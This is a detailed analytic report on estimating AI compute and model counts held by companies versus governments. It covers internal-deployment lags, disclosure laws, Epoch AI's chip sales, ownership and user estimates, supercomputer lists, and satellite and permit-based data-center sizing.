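Spending gives a rough idea of how much work never appears as a listed model. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. At $2 per chip-hour, the middle estimate for GPT-4.5's training run is about $370 million, or 7% of that spending. Even at the top of all Epoch's ranges, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total. Some of the rest went to other models OpenAI released, but much of it presumably went to experiments and unreleased models.

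Companies also have enough chips to train a very large model in private. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. It also estimates, from the electrical power OpenAI reported, that the company had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. A tenth of that capacity could complete a run of Grok 4's size in about two months.

A developer may use a large in-house model to write training data for a smaller one and release only the smaller model. It is unclear whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the larger model's. Epoch AI raises this question but does not answer it.

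#### How long the delay lasts

No developer publishes the dates on which its staff start using each model, so the lag between internal use and release has to be estimated from training dates. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 probably finished training in September 2024, five months before its release. OpenAI showed results from its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released the model four months later, in April 2025. When Epoch matched OpenAI's 2024 spending to models, it allowed about three months between training and release.

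Three to seven months is therefore a fair range for the time from the end of training, or the first public demonstration, to release, though these examples all come from one company and none is from 2026. Internal use may begin before training ends, if staff try out early versions, or some time after, because the model still needs further adjustment and safety tests. Only seven of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index disclose the stages of a release. Google, one of the seven, says it starts with internal tests, then moves to trusted outside testers and a small share of users.

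At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on Epoch's capability index, three to seven months of progress equals roughly four to eight points. In September 2026 the best OpenAI and Anthropic models were two points apart on that index, so a model in private use could easily lead the best public model by more than that model leads its nearest rival.

#### Which way this biases the comparison with states

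The delay has little effect on the number of models counted each year. Some models finished in 2024 are counted in 2025, and some finished in 2025 are counted in 2026, so the two roughly cancel out. Models that companies never disclose do make the industry count too low. The delay has a larger effect on comparisons of the best models, because public rankings show what companies had several months ago.

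Rankings that leave out unreleased models understate companies' lead over a state that buys AI on the open market, because a developer can use its newest model as soon as it works, while the state has to wait for the release. Secret government models would make the rankings overstate that lead, but a state would be ahead only if its model beat the companies' best in-house model, not just the best one on sale.

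The argument is weaker for the few governments with early access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test some models before release, and a restricted release can include government agencies among its vetted users. Those governments may have as much access as the company's other early partners, and more than most firms. But they do not own the model, and permission to test it is much narrower than permission to use it for government work.

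### What the law makes companies report

Legal requirements could in principle supply the missing data. The table compares three rules that apply to large developers. The first two are in force, and the third lapsed in 2025.

| Rule | Who receives the reports | Models that stay in-house | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Mostly exempt | A summary of the training data; a list of models with systemic risk |
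| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | A safety framework; a report on each new frontier model |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023 to 2025) | The US Department of Commerce | Covered, including planned training runs | Nothing |

The EU's rules come closest to collecting what the datasets lack. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the 10^25 threshold. It must also keep a confidential file with the model's size, training time and training compute, and give it to the AI Office on request. The code of practice that accompanies the Act only encourages companies to publish such information, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the Act requires little public transparency from model developers. The duties began in August 2025 and penalties a year later,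 too late for their effect to show in the 2025 scores. The main gap is that the Act's preamble exempts a model used purely internally if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use of models only as a source of catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state summaries of their assessments of this risk, but the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 does not require developers to publish training compute. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, but these reports will not produce a list of models either. China requires providers to register many public AI services and publishes lists of them, but its rules exempt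 models not offered to the public.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was the rule closest to a census. It required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the results of safety tests and who held the finished model. They also had to report the location and size of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100e at 8-bit speed. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule to make the reports quarterly. The reports were confidential, so even if the order had stayed in force, it would have informed the US government without changing the public counts.

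These rules barely apply to governments' own models. The EU Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, so a civilian agency that put a large model on the European market would have the same duties as a company, but an agency that built one for its own staff probably would not. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a contractor develops them. California's main duties depend on revenue, which a government laboratory does not have in the ordinary sense, and a US state has little power to regulate federal agencies. Executive Order 14110 required model reports from companies, and its reporting threshold for computing clusters was about seven times the capacity of the Energy Department's Frontier supercomputer.

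## Chip sales and who owns the chips

A count of models includes only what developers choose to disclose. Chip sales are harder to hide because Nvidia and other listed chipmakers have to publish their revenue, which includes sales to secretive buyers. Three linked datasets build on these disclosures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips the main designers have sold, *AI Chip Owners* divides those chips among owners, and *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use.

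### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, so most of the work concerns Nvidia. The basic calculation is a division:

chips sold = revenue from a type of chip ÷ average price of that chip

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data starts with Nvidia's revenue from computing products for data centers, about $102 billion in the year to January 2025. Nvidia does not regularly break this revenue down by type of chip, so Epoch works out the split from what Nvidia's managers tell investors. For example, they said Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, made up nearly 70% of this revenue in the quarter to April 2025.

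Prices are less certain, because Epoch pieces them together from press reports and analysts' estimates. It assumes that the H100 and its close successor, the H200, sold for $25,000 to $32,000 each in 2024. Epoch estimates that Nvidia took in about $126 billion from these two chips by October 2025, which would mean 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000.

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them from the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom had about $20 billion in AI chip revenue in 2025, and Epoch estimates that roughly $12 billion of it came from Google's TPUs. Neither company publishes the price, so Epoch estimates what a TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin:

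price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch considers margins from 50% to 65% plausible, which would put the price between $2,000 and about $2,860. The margin alone can change the estimated number of TPUs by a factor of 1.4.

Amazon rents out its Trainium chips instead of selling them, so Epoch can't estimate their number by dividing sales revenue by price. It relies mainly on Amazon's statement in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. For the Chinese company Huawei, Epoch chooses among outside estimates, which range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips for 2025.

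Because most of the inputs are ranges, Epoch AI combines them in a simulation. The program picks a random value from each range, such as a price or a profit margin, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this thousands of times. The median result is the published estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of a 90% confidence interval, which typically extends a factor of about 1.5 in each direction. The interval's reliability depends on how well the input ranges were chosen. In its notes on Huawei, Epoch AI calls the confidence intervals "relatively unprincipled" and advises readers not to take them too literally.

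The sales data leave out chips from smaller designers such as Intel and Cerebras, and chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch thinks these add up to less than 10% of the world's AI compute. Epoch also doesn't subtract retired chips, which makes its total slightly too high.

### Two totals for the same date

Stanford HAI's figure of 17.1 million H100e for the end of 2025 and Epoch AI's later figure of 20 million are two versions of this estimate. Nvidia's portion grew from 11.4 million in the first to over 13 million in the second.

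Epoch's estimate for Amazon was too high. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, mostly by working back from two large data centers, and was "relatively confident" that the number exceeded two million. Amazon then reported 1.4 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction in March. The AI Index's figure for Amazon, about 1.9 million H100e, still matches the old estimate, so it is probably about 0.7 million H100e too high.

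The same log shows that Epoch raised its estimate of the compute of Google's TPUs by 36%, because it now assumes that production switched to newer models sooner. Such revisions can be large for a single company's own chips, but they change the world total much less. The Trainium2 correction, for example, was about 4% of the world total.

### Dividing the chips among owners

Epoch AI assigns all TPUs through 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia does not publish its sales to each customer. The main buyers are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch's *Methodology* for the ownership data combines three kinds of evidence about these buyers.

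For most of 2025, Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers", which Epoch takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, brought in about half of its data center revenue. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia said its top five customers, which Epoch takes to include Meta, brought in slightly over 50%. The hyperscalers' share had therefore fallen, since about the same share now covered five companies instead of four.

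Epoch then uses analysts' estimates to divide this revenue among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts published each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue, and the research firm Omdia published the number of chips each had bought in 2024. Epoch averages the two and converts the result to a share of data center revenue, which was about 88% of Nvidia's total. For example, Meta's 9.5% of total revenue becomes 11% of data center revenue.

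Finally, Epoch compares the results with capital spending, which is what companies spend on buildings and equipment. Meta's capital spending grew quickly in 2025, presumably because of AI. If Meta had still accounted for only 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue, Nvidia would have received a smaller part of Meta's spending than the year before, which seems unlikely. Epoch therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to 13%.

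| Company | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue, 2024 | Share assumed for 2025 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% | None; capital spending fits a stable share |
| Meta | 11% | 13% | Fast growth in capital spending |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% | Nvidia's statements about cloud companies imply more |
| Google | 8% | 9% | Same as for Amazon |
| Oracle | 5% | 7–8% | Capital spending about half of Meta's, mostly on computing equipment |

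For the last quarter, Epoch lowered all five shares until they added up to 53%.

#### The correction for discounts

A company's share of revenue is not quite its share of chips, because the largest buyers pay less per chip. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less for Nvidia servers than smaller cloud companies do. Let *d* be the discount and *h* the hyperscalers' share of the market. If everyone else pays a price *p*, hyperscalers pay *p*(1 − *d*), and the average price is

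*h* × *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*) × *p* = *p*(1 − *hd*)

Dividing this average by the price hyperscalers pay gives the number by which Epoch has to multiply their chips:

(1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50%, a 5% discount gives 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03, and a 10% discount gives 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. In either case, a company that accounts for 20% of the revenue would have about 21% of the chips. Even a 20% discount would give only 1.13, so an error in this step matters little.

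Hyperscalers also have no use for the slower chips that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. Epoch leaves those out before it applies the shares.

### The hyperscalers' share

According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google was the largest owner, with about 5 million H100 equivalents, or a quarter of the total, and almost 4 million of that was in TPUs. The analysis stops at the end of 2025 because the data for the first quarter of 2026 were not yet final.

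The table below uses a common base of 20 million H100e for Epoch's estimates for individual owners. The second and last rows are calculated by subtraction.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100e (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | 6.9 | 34% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 12% |
| Customers based in China | 1.0 | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
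| Everyone else | 3.4 | 17% |

CoreWeave is the largest neocloud, a newer kind of cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. Epoch estimates that roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to owners it does not list separately. This agrees with the last row, since a quarter of 13 million is about 3.3 million.

Epoch AI's April 2026 announcement of the ownership data put the hyperscalers' share at "over 70%", which matches the other analysis but is less precise. But its newsletter said the same five companies controlled about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. Both newsletter figures are three or four points lower than those in the other analysis. A different version of the data, or loose rounding, would explain the difference better than a change in who owned the chips.

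The five hyperscalers own 71% of all AI chips, and figures of about 60% usually measure something else. Nvidia chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, whoever owns them. The hyperscalers also own around 60% of Nvidia's chips, which is lower than 71% because it excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Some definitions of a hyperscaler leave out Oracle, which probably owned about 4% of the world total, so the other four would have roughly two-thirds.

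### How far the data depend on company statements

Nearly all the evidence comes from companies that sell or buy the chips. Nvidia's revenue is in its audited accounts, but its figures on final customers are less reliable because hyperscalers often buy through server manufacturers. Nvidia says it estimates its revenue from these indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data.

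Some of the apparent agreement also arises because Epoch chose the hyperscalers' shares for 2025 to fit Nvidia's statements, so the fit does not test either. Epoch also partly fitted its chip count to Nvidia's figure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had sold 4 million H100s and H200s by October 2025, not counting China, and Epoch's model gives 4.3 million. In January 2026 Epoch found a programming error that had made its prices too high. Correcting it raised the estimated number of chips above what Huang's figure allowed, and Epoch raised its price assumptions to compensate.

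Huang's figure of 3 million Blackwell chips is a better test. Epoch's model gives 2.54 million, about 15% too few. The estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was much less accurate, differing by a factor of 1.8 from the number Amazon later published.

CoreWeave's disclosures allow the most detailed check on a single owner. When it filed to go public, CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2024. In 2025 it published only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts by the end of the year. Epoch converted the added power into chips, assuming that CoreWeave bought the same mix of models as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and estimated that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e in operation. Chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed bring the total to about 850,000 H100e.

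Epoch then tested the result in two ways:

- **Revenue.** At typical rental prices, and with customers renting 80% of the capacity, the estimated chips would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025. CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.
- **Power.** A large data center in Abilene, Texas, has about 864 H100e per megawatt by Epoch's estimate. At that rate, 850 megawatts would support 734,000 H100e, or 6% less than the main estimate.

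The revenue test is more useful because the original calculation did not use revenue. The power test reuses the 850 megawatts, and the Abilene figure is itself an estimate by Epoch. Both tests depend on what CoreWeave reports, but a company would find it hard to misstate its chips, power and revenue while keeping all three consistent.

Sales estimates can also be checked against what factories could have produced. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components estimates how much silicon, memory and packaging capacity the reported chips would have needed, and compares this with the available supply. If the chips needed more than the industry could produce, the sales estimate must be too high, but the check can't detect an estimate that is too low. Epoch AI says that its yearly component figures agree with those of several outside analysts, but that errors in the number of chips carry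 over into its component figures.

The comparison between firms and states depends on the size of the table's last row, "everyone else", which would include most government owners. Whether Google or Microsoft owns a given chip hardly matters. If Google had only half as many TPUs as Epoch estimates, the world total would shrink and everyone else's share would rise from 17% to 19%. An error in the division of Nvidia's chips would have a larger effect. If hyperscalers owned 50% of them rather than 60%, everyone else would have about 24% of the world's compute and the hyperscalers about 64%.

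### Where governments are

None of the three datasets has a separate category for governments. Epoch's ownership data list companies, customers in China, and "Other". Epoch AI's *FAQ* mentions US national laboratories among the owners in "Other", along with neoclouds, businesses that buy their own chips and sovereign AI projects, but gives no breakdown.

Epoch's world total can include chips that a government owns secretly, but without identifying the owner. If an intelligence agency bought Nvidia chips through a server manufacturer, the sale would be part of Nvidia's revenue and the chips would be in the total. Counts of models, by contrast, omit secret government models altogether. The chip total does omit chips from designers that Epoch does not track and any that a government designed and made for itself.

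One government purchase is visible because of its unusual hardware. El Capitan, a supercomputer at the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has about 44,500 AMD MI300A chips, which are made mainly for scientific computing. Epoch assigns all MI300As to "Other". They amount to about 44,000 H100e, or 0.2% of the world total.

The category "China" combines any government-owned chips with those owned by private companies. Epoch AI assigns chips to it by type, including all of Huawei's AI chips, the reduced versions that Nvidia and AMD made for the Chinese market, and some older Nvidia chips from before the export limits. According to Epoch AI, these chips made up just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers owned. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

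Despite the name, most owners of the chips Nvidia counts as "sovereign AI" are companies, many of them neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia says the demand comes mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Sovereign AI's 15% share of Nvidia's data center revenue would correspond to about 1.2 million of the roughly 8 million H100e Nvidia sold in 2025, or 6% of the world total. That would be far too high as an estimate of what governments own, though it also leaves out anything the US government bought.

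Epoch's loose definition of ownership could also hide some public money. Epoch aims to show who controls the chips and does not apply strict legal or financial criteria. When outside investors own part of a data center, Epoch may still assign all its chips to the technology company, as it does with xAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis. A state investment fund with a stake in such a site would not appear in the count.

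### Owning chips and using them

OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the largest users of AI compute, but they do not appear in the ownership table because they rent almost all the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's chip-user estimates, published in September 2026, cover both companies, along with three developers that belong to larger companies. The last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

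| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (millions of H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own figures for power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and an estimated share of them |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A memo by OpenAI about Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and an estimated share of them |
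| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its data centers |

The estimate for OpenAI is fairly solid. Epoch converted the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported into chips, and separately estimated the number of chips from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. The two methods gave 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100e. For the end of 2024, they agreed less well, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

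Anthropic's figure is based on a claim by its rival OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Both numbers could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for it, since it uses many of Amazon's and Google's cheaper chips. Epoch therefore gives the estimate a wider range.

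For DeepMind, Google's AI lab, Epoch has to work down from everything Google owns:

1. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which an estimated 69%, or 3.4 million, was already running.
2. Google says that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business.
3. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall.
4. That leaves DeepMind with about 1.6 million H100e.

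The rest goes to cloud customers, including Anthropic, and to services such as search and advertising. The shares in the third step are the weak point, and Epoch admits they involve "significant guesswork". Meta's compute is also hard to divide, because the company uses much of it to choose the posts and advertisements people see on its sites.

Epoch also counts cloud customers' use differently for Anthropic and OpenAI. When customers use Anthropic's models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Epoch counts the compute as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for it. Epoch probably does not count the compute for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, which could equal as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own capacity. If a government agency used OpenAI's models this way, the compute would therefore probably be missing from OpenAI's total.

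During 2026, the gap between who owns AI chips and who uses them has widened in some cases and narrowed in others. SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. Anthropic has also ordered $21 billion of TPUs for itself, and Epoch expects it to own 10% to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026.

The five developers together used about 6 million H100e at the end of 2025. If about 16 million were in operation by then, about 10 million had other uses or users, including recommendation systems, smaller AI companies and the cloud companies' other customers. Those customers include governments that rent chips, but none of Epoch's three datasets separates them from businesses.

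## Lists of computing clusters and satellite surveys of data centers

Chip sales data show roughly how much AI compute exists, but they group government owners under "Other". Researchers can identify more of these owners by listing the machines themselves, because a large machine usually has a known owner. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published in April 2025 by Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim, uses such a list. It reports the most cited figure on firms and states, that companies' share of the world's AI computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

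### The list behind the 80% figure

The researchers counted a system as an AI supercomputer if it contained chips suited to AI, stood on a single campus and, when it began operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. The 1% threshold stayed below 1,000 H100 equivalents until August 2024 and reached 2,000 by March 2025, when the leading machine was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 Nvidia chips.

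To find candidates, the researchers ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" (a GPU is the type of chip that Nvidia makes), searching the years since 2019 in 12-day periods. The searches led to more than 20,000 websites, and OpenAI's GPT-4o model extracted the names and chip counts of any machines mentioned there. After removing duplicates, the researchers checked the remaining 2,500 or so possible machines by hand. They also took entries from existing lists such as the TOP500, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for machines in China and Hong Kong.

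The list contained 501 systems from 2019 to 2025 and 225 older ones. Before calculating shares, the researchers dropped planned machines, possible duplicates and doubtful cases, which left 470. They then added up the machines' peak 16-bit speeds by sector.

A machine is private if a company owns it and public if a government or university does. It is "public/private" if owners from both sectors share it, or if a government paid more than 25% of the cost of a company's project. "Public" covers more than state-owned machines because it includes those of every university.

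Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with 427 clusters. As of May 2025, companies owned 80% of the listed performance, public bodies 9% and the mixed group 11%. More than half of the 20% that people often credit to the public sector is therefore in the mixed group.

The 25% rule could matter much more in future. Epoch's list includes a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 will build and operate with several American companies. Epoch very roughly estimates that the campus's second phase, planned for 2030, will have a capacity of 20 million H100e, about as much as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch labels the project public/private, so the private share could fall sharply if it goes ahead, even if American companies use most of the chips.

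### Two growth rates

This research reports two pairs of growth rates, one for the largest machines in each sector and one for all the listed machines together. People often quote these rates without specifying what grew.

| Growth per year since 2019 | Companies | Public sector |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of the leading machines | 2.7-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Total performance of all listed machines | 2.7-fold | 1.8-fold |

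The numbers are nearly the same, but only the second row is relevant to the 80% figure. That row also fits the shares well. At the start of 2019, companies had about 40% and public bodies about 60%, a ratio of 0.67 to one. Annual growth of 2.7-fold for companies and 1.8-fold for public bodies multiplies this ratio by 1.5 each year, which would bring it to about 8.7 by May 2025, close to the 8.9 calculated from Epoch's shares of 80% and 9%.

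The first row shows how far the biggest public machines have fallen behind private ones. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge laboratory. By March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan, had 22% of the performance of Colossus. El Capitan cost about $600 million, and the hardware for Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion. Governments also tend to build only a few of these machines for research, while a large technology company may build dozens to serve its customers.

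### How unequal coverage would change the result

The list covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. This range comes mainly from comparing the list's chip counts with outside estimates of chip production and of purchases by large companies. Epoch AI has since marked the dataset as deprecated and refers readers to a newer database of data centers.

Because coverage is so low, a single machine can noticeably change the estimated shares. Colossus provided about a sixth of the listed performance, and without it the private share would have been about 76%.

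Epoch gives a 90% confidence interval of 69% to 87% for the private share. It got this range by drawing a thousand random samples from the 427 clusters and recalculating the shares for each. The interval shows how much the result depends on which of the known clusters happened to be on the list, but it can't correct for a type of machine that the researchers systematically missed.

As in any comparison of firms and states, that error depends on unequal coverage. If *r* is the coverage of private capacity divided by the coverage of public capacity, then

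true private share = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × *r*)

| *r* | Coverage of companies compared with public bodies | True private share |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | One-eighth as good | 97% |
| 1/4 | One-quarter as good | 94% |
| 1 | Equal | 80% |
| 2 | Twice as good | 67% |
| 4 | Four times as good | 50% |

The formula counts all the mixed machines as public, which favors states. Leaving them out and comparing only the 80% with the 9% would make firms and public bodies equal at an *r* of about 9. With the mixed machines counted as public again, the low end of Epoch's interval, a private share of 69%, would lower that *r* to 2.2.

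#### Which values of *r* are plausible

Most of the evidence suggests *r* is below 1. Public laboratories announce their machines, partly because they want scientists to use them, while companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet. The researchers found 43% of the H100s that Meta reportedly owned, but only 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. They also found less than 4% of Google's own TPU chips. They believe they covered government machines much better. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, also describes national machines as easy to count exactly and private fleets as larger and harder to observe.

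In the extreme case, the list would include every public machine. If overall coverage was 15%, the list would then cover only about 12% of companies' capacity, which would put *r* at about 1/8 and the true private share at 97%.

Secret agencies are the main reason to consider a higher value. For public bodies to have owned as much capacity as companies, with the list's overall coverage unchanged, the researchers would have to have found 24% of company capacity and only 6% of public capacity. Public bodies would then have owned about 3.5 million H100e missing from the list, equal to 17 machines the size of Colossus and nearly half of all AI compute at the time.

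The ownership estimates for the end of 2025 limit *r* more tightly, because they attribute 78% of the world's AI compute to named companies. Even if governments owned all the rest, including everything in China, *r* would be only about 1.1. The comparison is rough, because the dates differ by several months and the ownership data omit chips that governments made for themselves. Still, a value of 2 is hard to defend, and 4 is not credible. The most likely range is 1/8 to 1, which means companies owned 80% to 97% of AI compute in 2025.

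Epoch's list includes a Microsoft machine in Iowa that is cut off from the internet and serves US intelligence agencies. Epoch labels it private because Microsoft owns it. Microsoft announced the machine in May 2024 without giving its size, so it is left out of the calculation of the private share. If Microsoft disclosed the size, the machine would raise that share, even though all its known users work for the government.

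The list may also overstate public bodies' AI capability by including machines that do little AI work. Epoch says many clusters of AI chips are used for purposes unrelated to AI, and some lack the connections between chips that the most demanding AI work needs. The researchers added up the chips' theoretical performance, so a machine used mainly for climate or weapons simulations counted in full.

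### Counting state-backed machines

The AI Index uses similar data to count machines instead of adding up their performance. Stanford HAI gives these totals for "public or public-private" AI supercomputers by 2025:

| Region | Machines |
|---|---|
| China | 85 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 44 |
| North America | 41 |
| East Asia and Pacific, without China | 27 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8 |
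| Middle East and North Africa | 3 |
| South Asia | 2 |

The last three numbers are from the chart and main text. The chapter's summary seems to swap the numbers for Latin America and the Middle East.

China appears to have twice as many state-backed machines as North America, but the count does not reflect their size. El Capitan, at about 44,000 H100e, adds one to North America's total, as would a new cluster of 1,000 H100e. Epoch lists the public Chinese machines without names and with rounded figures. One has about 500 chips and another about 200,000, and each presumably adds one to China's 85.

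Older machines distort the count further. According to Epoch AI, a machine from before 2017 needed only 10^16 operations per second to qualify, which ten H100 chips can now reach at 16-bit precision. A new cluster needs the equivalent of at least 1,000 H100s. Epoch also creates a new record when an upgrade raises a machine's performance by more than 20% or replaces most of its chips. A running total that included both the old and new records would count the same site twice.

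The Index links to Epoch's page on data centers, but the numbers in its chart almost certainly come from the deprecated list of clusters. The text describes "large-scale GPU clusters", and the chart starts in 2010, as the old list does. The Index also leaves out planned systems because they are subject to change and "carry inherently lower confidence", and the page for the old list has a notice with closely matching wording. The data centers database could not have supplied the chart's numbers, because it mostly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later and had only 96 sites in November 2026, while the chart shows 210 state-backed machines.

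The 85 machines and the 80% figure therefore come from the same dataset and share its low coverage. The Index notes that privately owned clusters account for most of the world's large-scale AI compute, and that public bodies can use many of them through cloud services. Europe went from three clusters in 2018 to 44, and the Index attributes much of that rise to a joint European supercomputing program. The growth is probably real, but the number of clusters doesn't measure how much compute Europe gained.

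### Finding data centers from above

For the newer database, Epoch AI checks company disclosures against satellite images and permits. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reported that the database began with 13 large sites in the United States, which held about 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide. A year later, Epoch AI listed 96 sites, mostly American, whose computing equipment could draw 15.1 gigawatts. Including cooling and other needs, the sites could draw 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

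Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases. Sometimes it has only a rough location. After the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers looked through satellite images of Madison County until they saw a large area of cleared land. They identified the buildings there by comparing them with a known Amazon data center in Indiana. While searching for a Meta site in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers.

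A data center can look like a warehouse from above, so Epoch's researchers look for large cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Older images help them date each stage of construction, such as when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs.

Permits add details that images can't show. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally need an air quality permit, and the application gives their number and power. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, so their combined power suggests how much the site can draw. This estimate is becoming less reliable for the largest AI sites, some of which have backup power far below their peak demand.

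### From cooling towers to chips

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips draw. Epoch fitted its cooling model to the specifications of hundreds of products, relating each unit's capacity to features such as the number and diameter of its fans. A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how the estimate works:

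1. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower.
2. The towers also remove heat from power supplies and lighting, so the computing equipment draws somewhat less than 210.5 megawatts. Epoch usually assumes that a Google site as a whole draws 1.2 times as much as its computing equipment. This puts the equipment between 175 and 210 megawatts.
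3. Epoch divides the equipment's power by the power per chip, including each chip's share of the rest of the server and the network. If it does not know the type of chip, it infers this from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.
4. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed gives the compute.

A permit confirms the first step. It gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling:

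144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The model's result is within 1% of this. The later steps are less certain, because the amount of compute per megawatt depends on the chips. Epoch's figures for four of the largest sites show the spread:

| Site | Chip owner | Power of computing equipment (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
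| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

New Carlisle has the most power but less compute than Colossus 2 or Abilene, probably because Amazon uses its own Trainium chips there. At the rates in the table, the Omaha building could contain about 140,000 to 260,000 H100e, or less if its chips are older. The smallest of the four sites has more than 17 times the compute of El Capitan.

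#### How accurate the model is

Judging by product specifications, a site's true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice the errors have been smaller. In the two cases where Epoch learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly exact. Where it had another figure to compare with, such as one calculated from the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch thinks 80% of its estimates of equipment power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

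These tests probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch adjusted the model using the same reference data. Its largest error was larger before the adjustment. A fairer test would use sites that Epoch didn't use to build the model.

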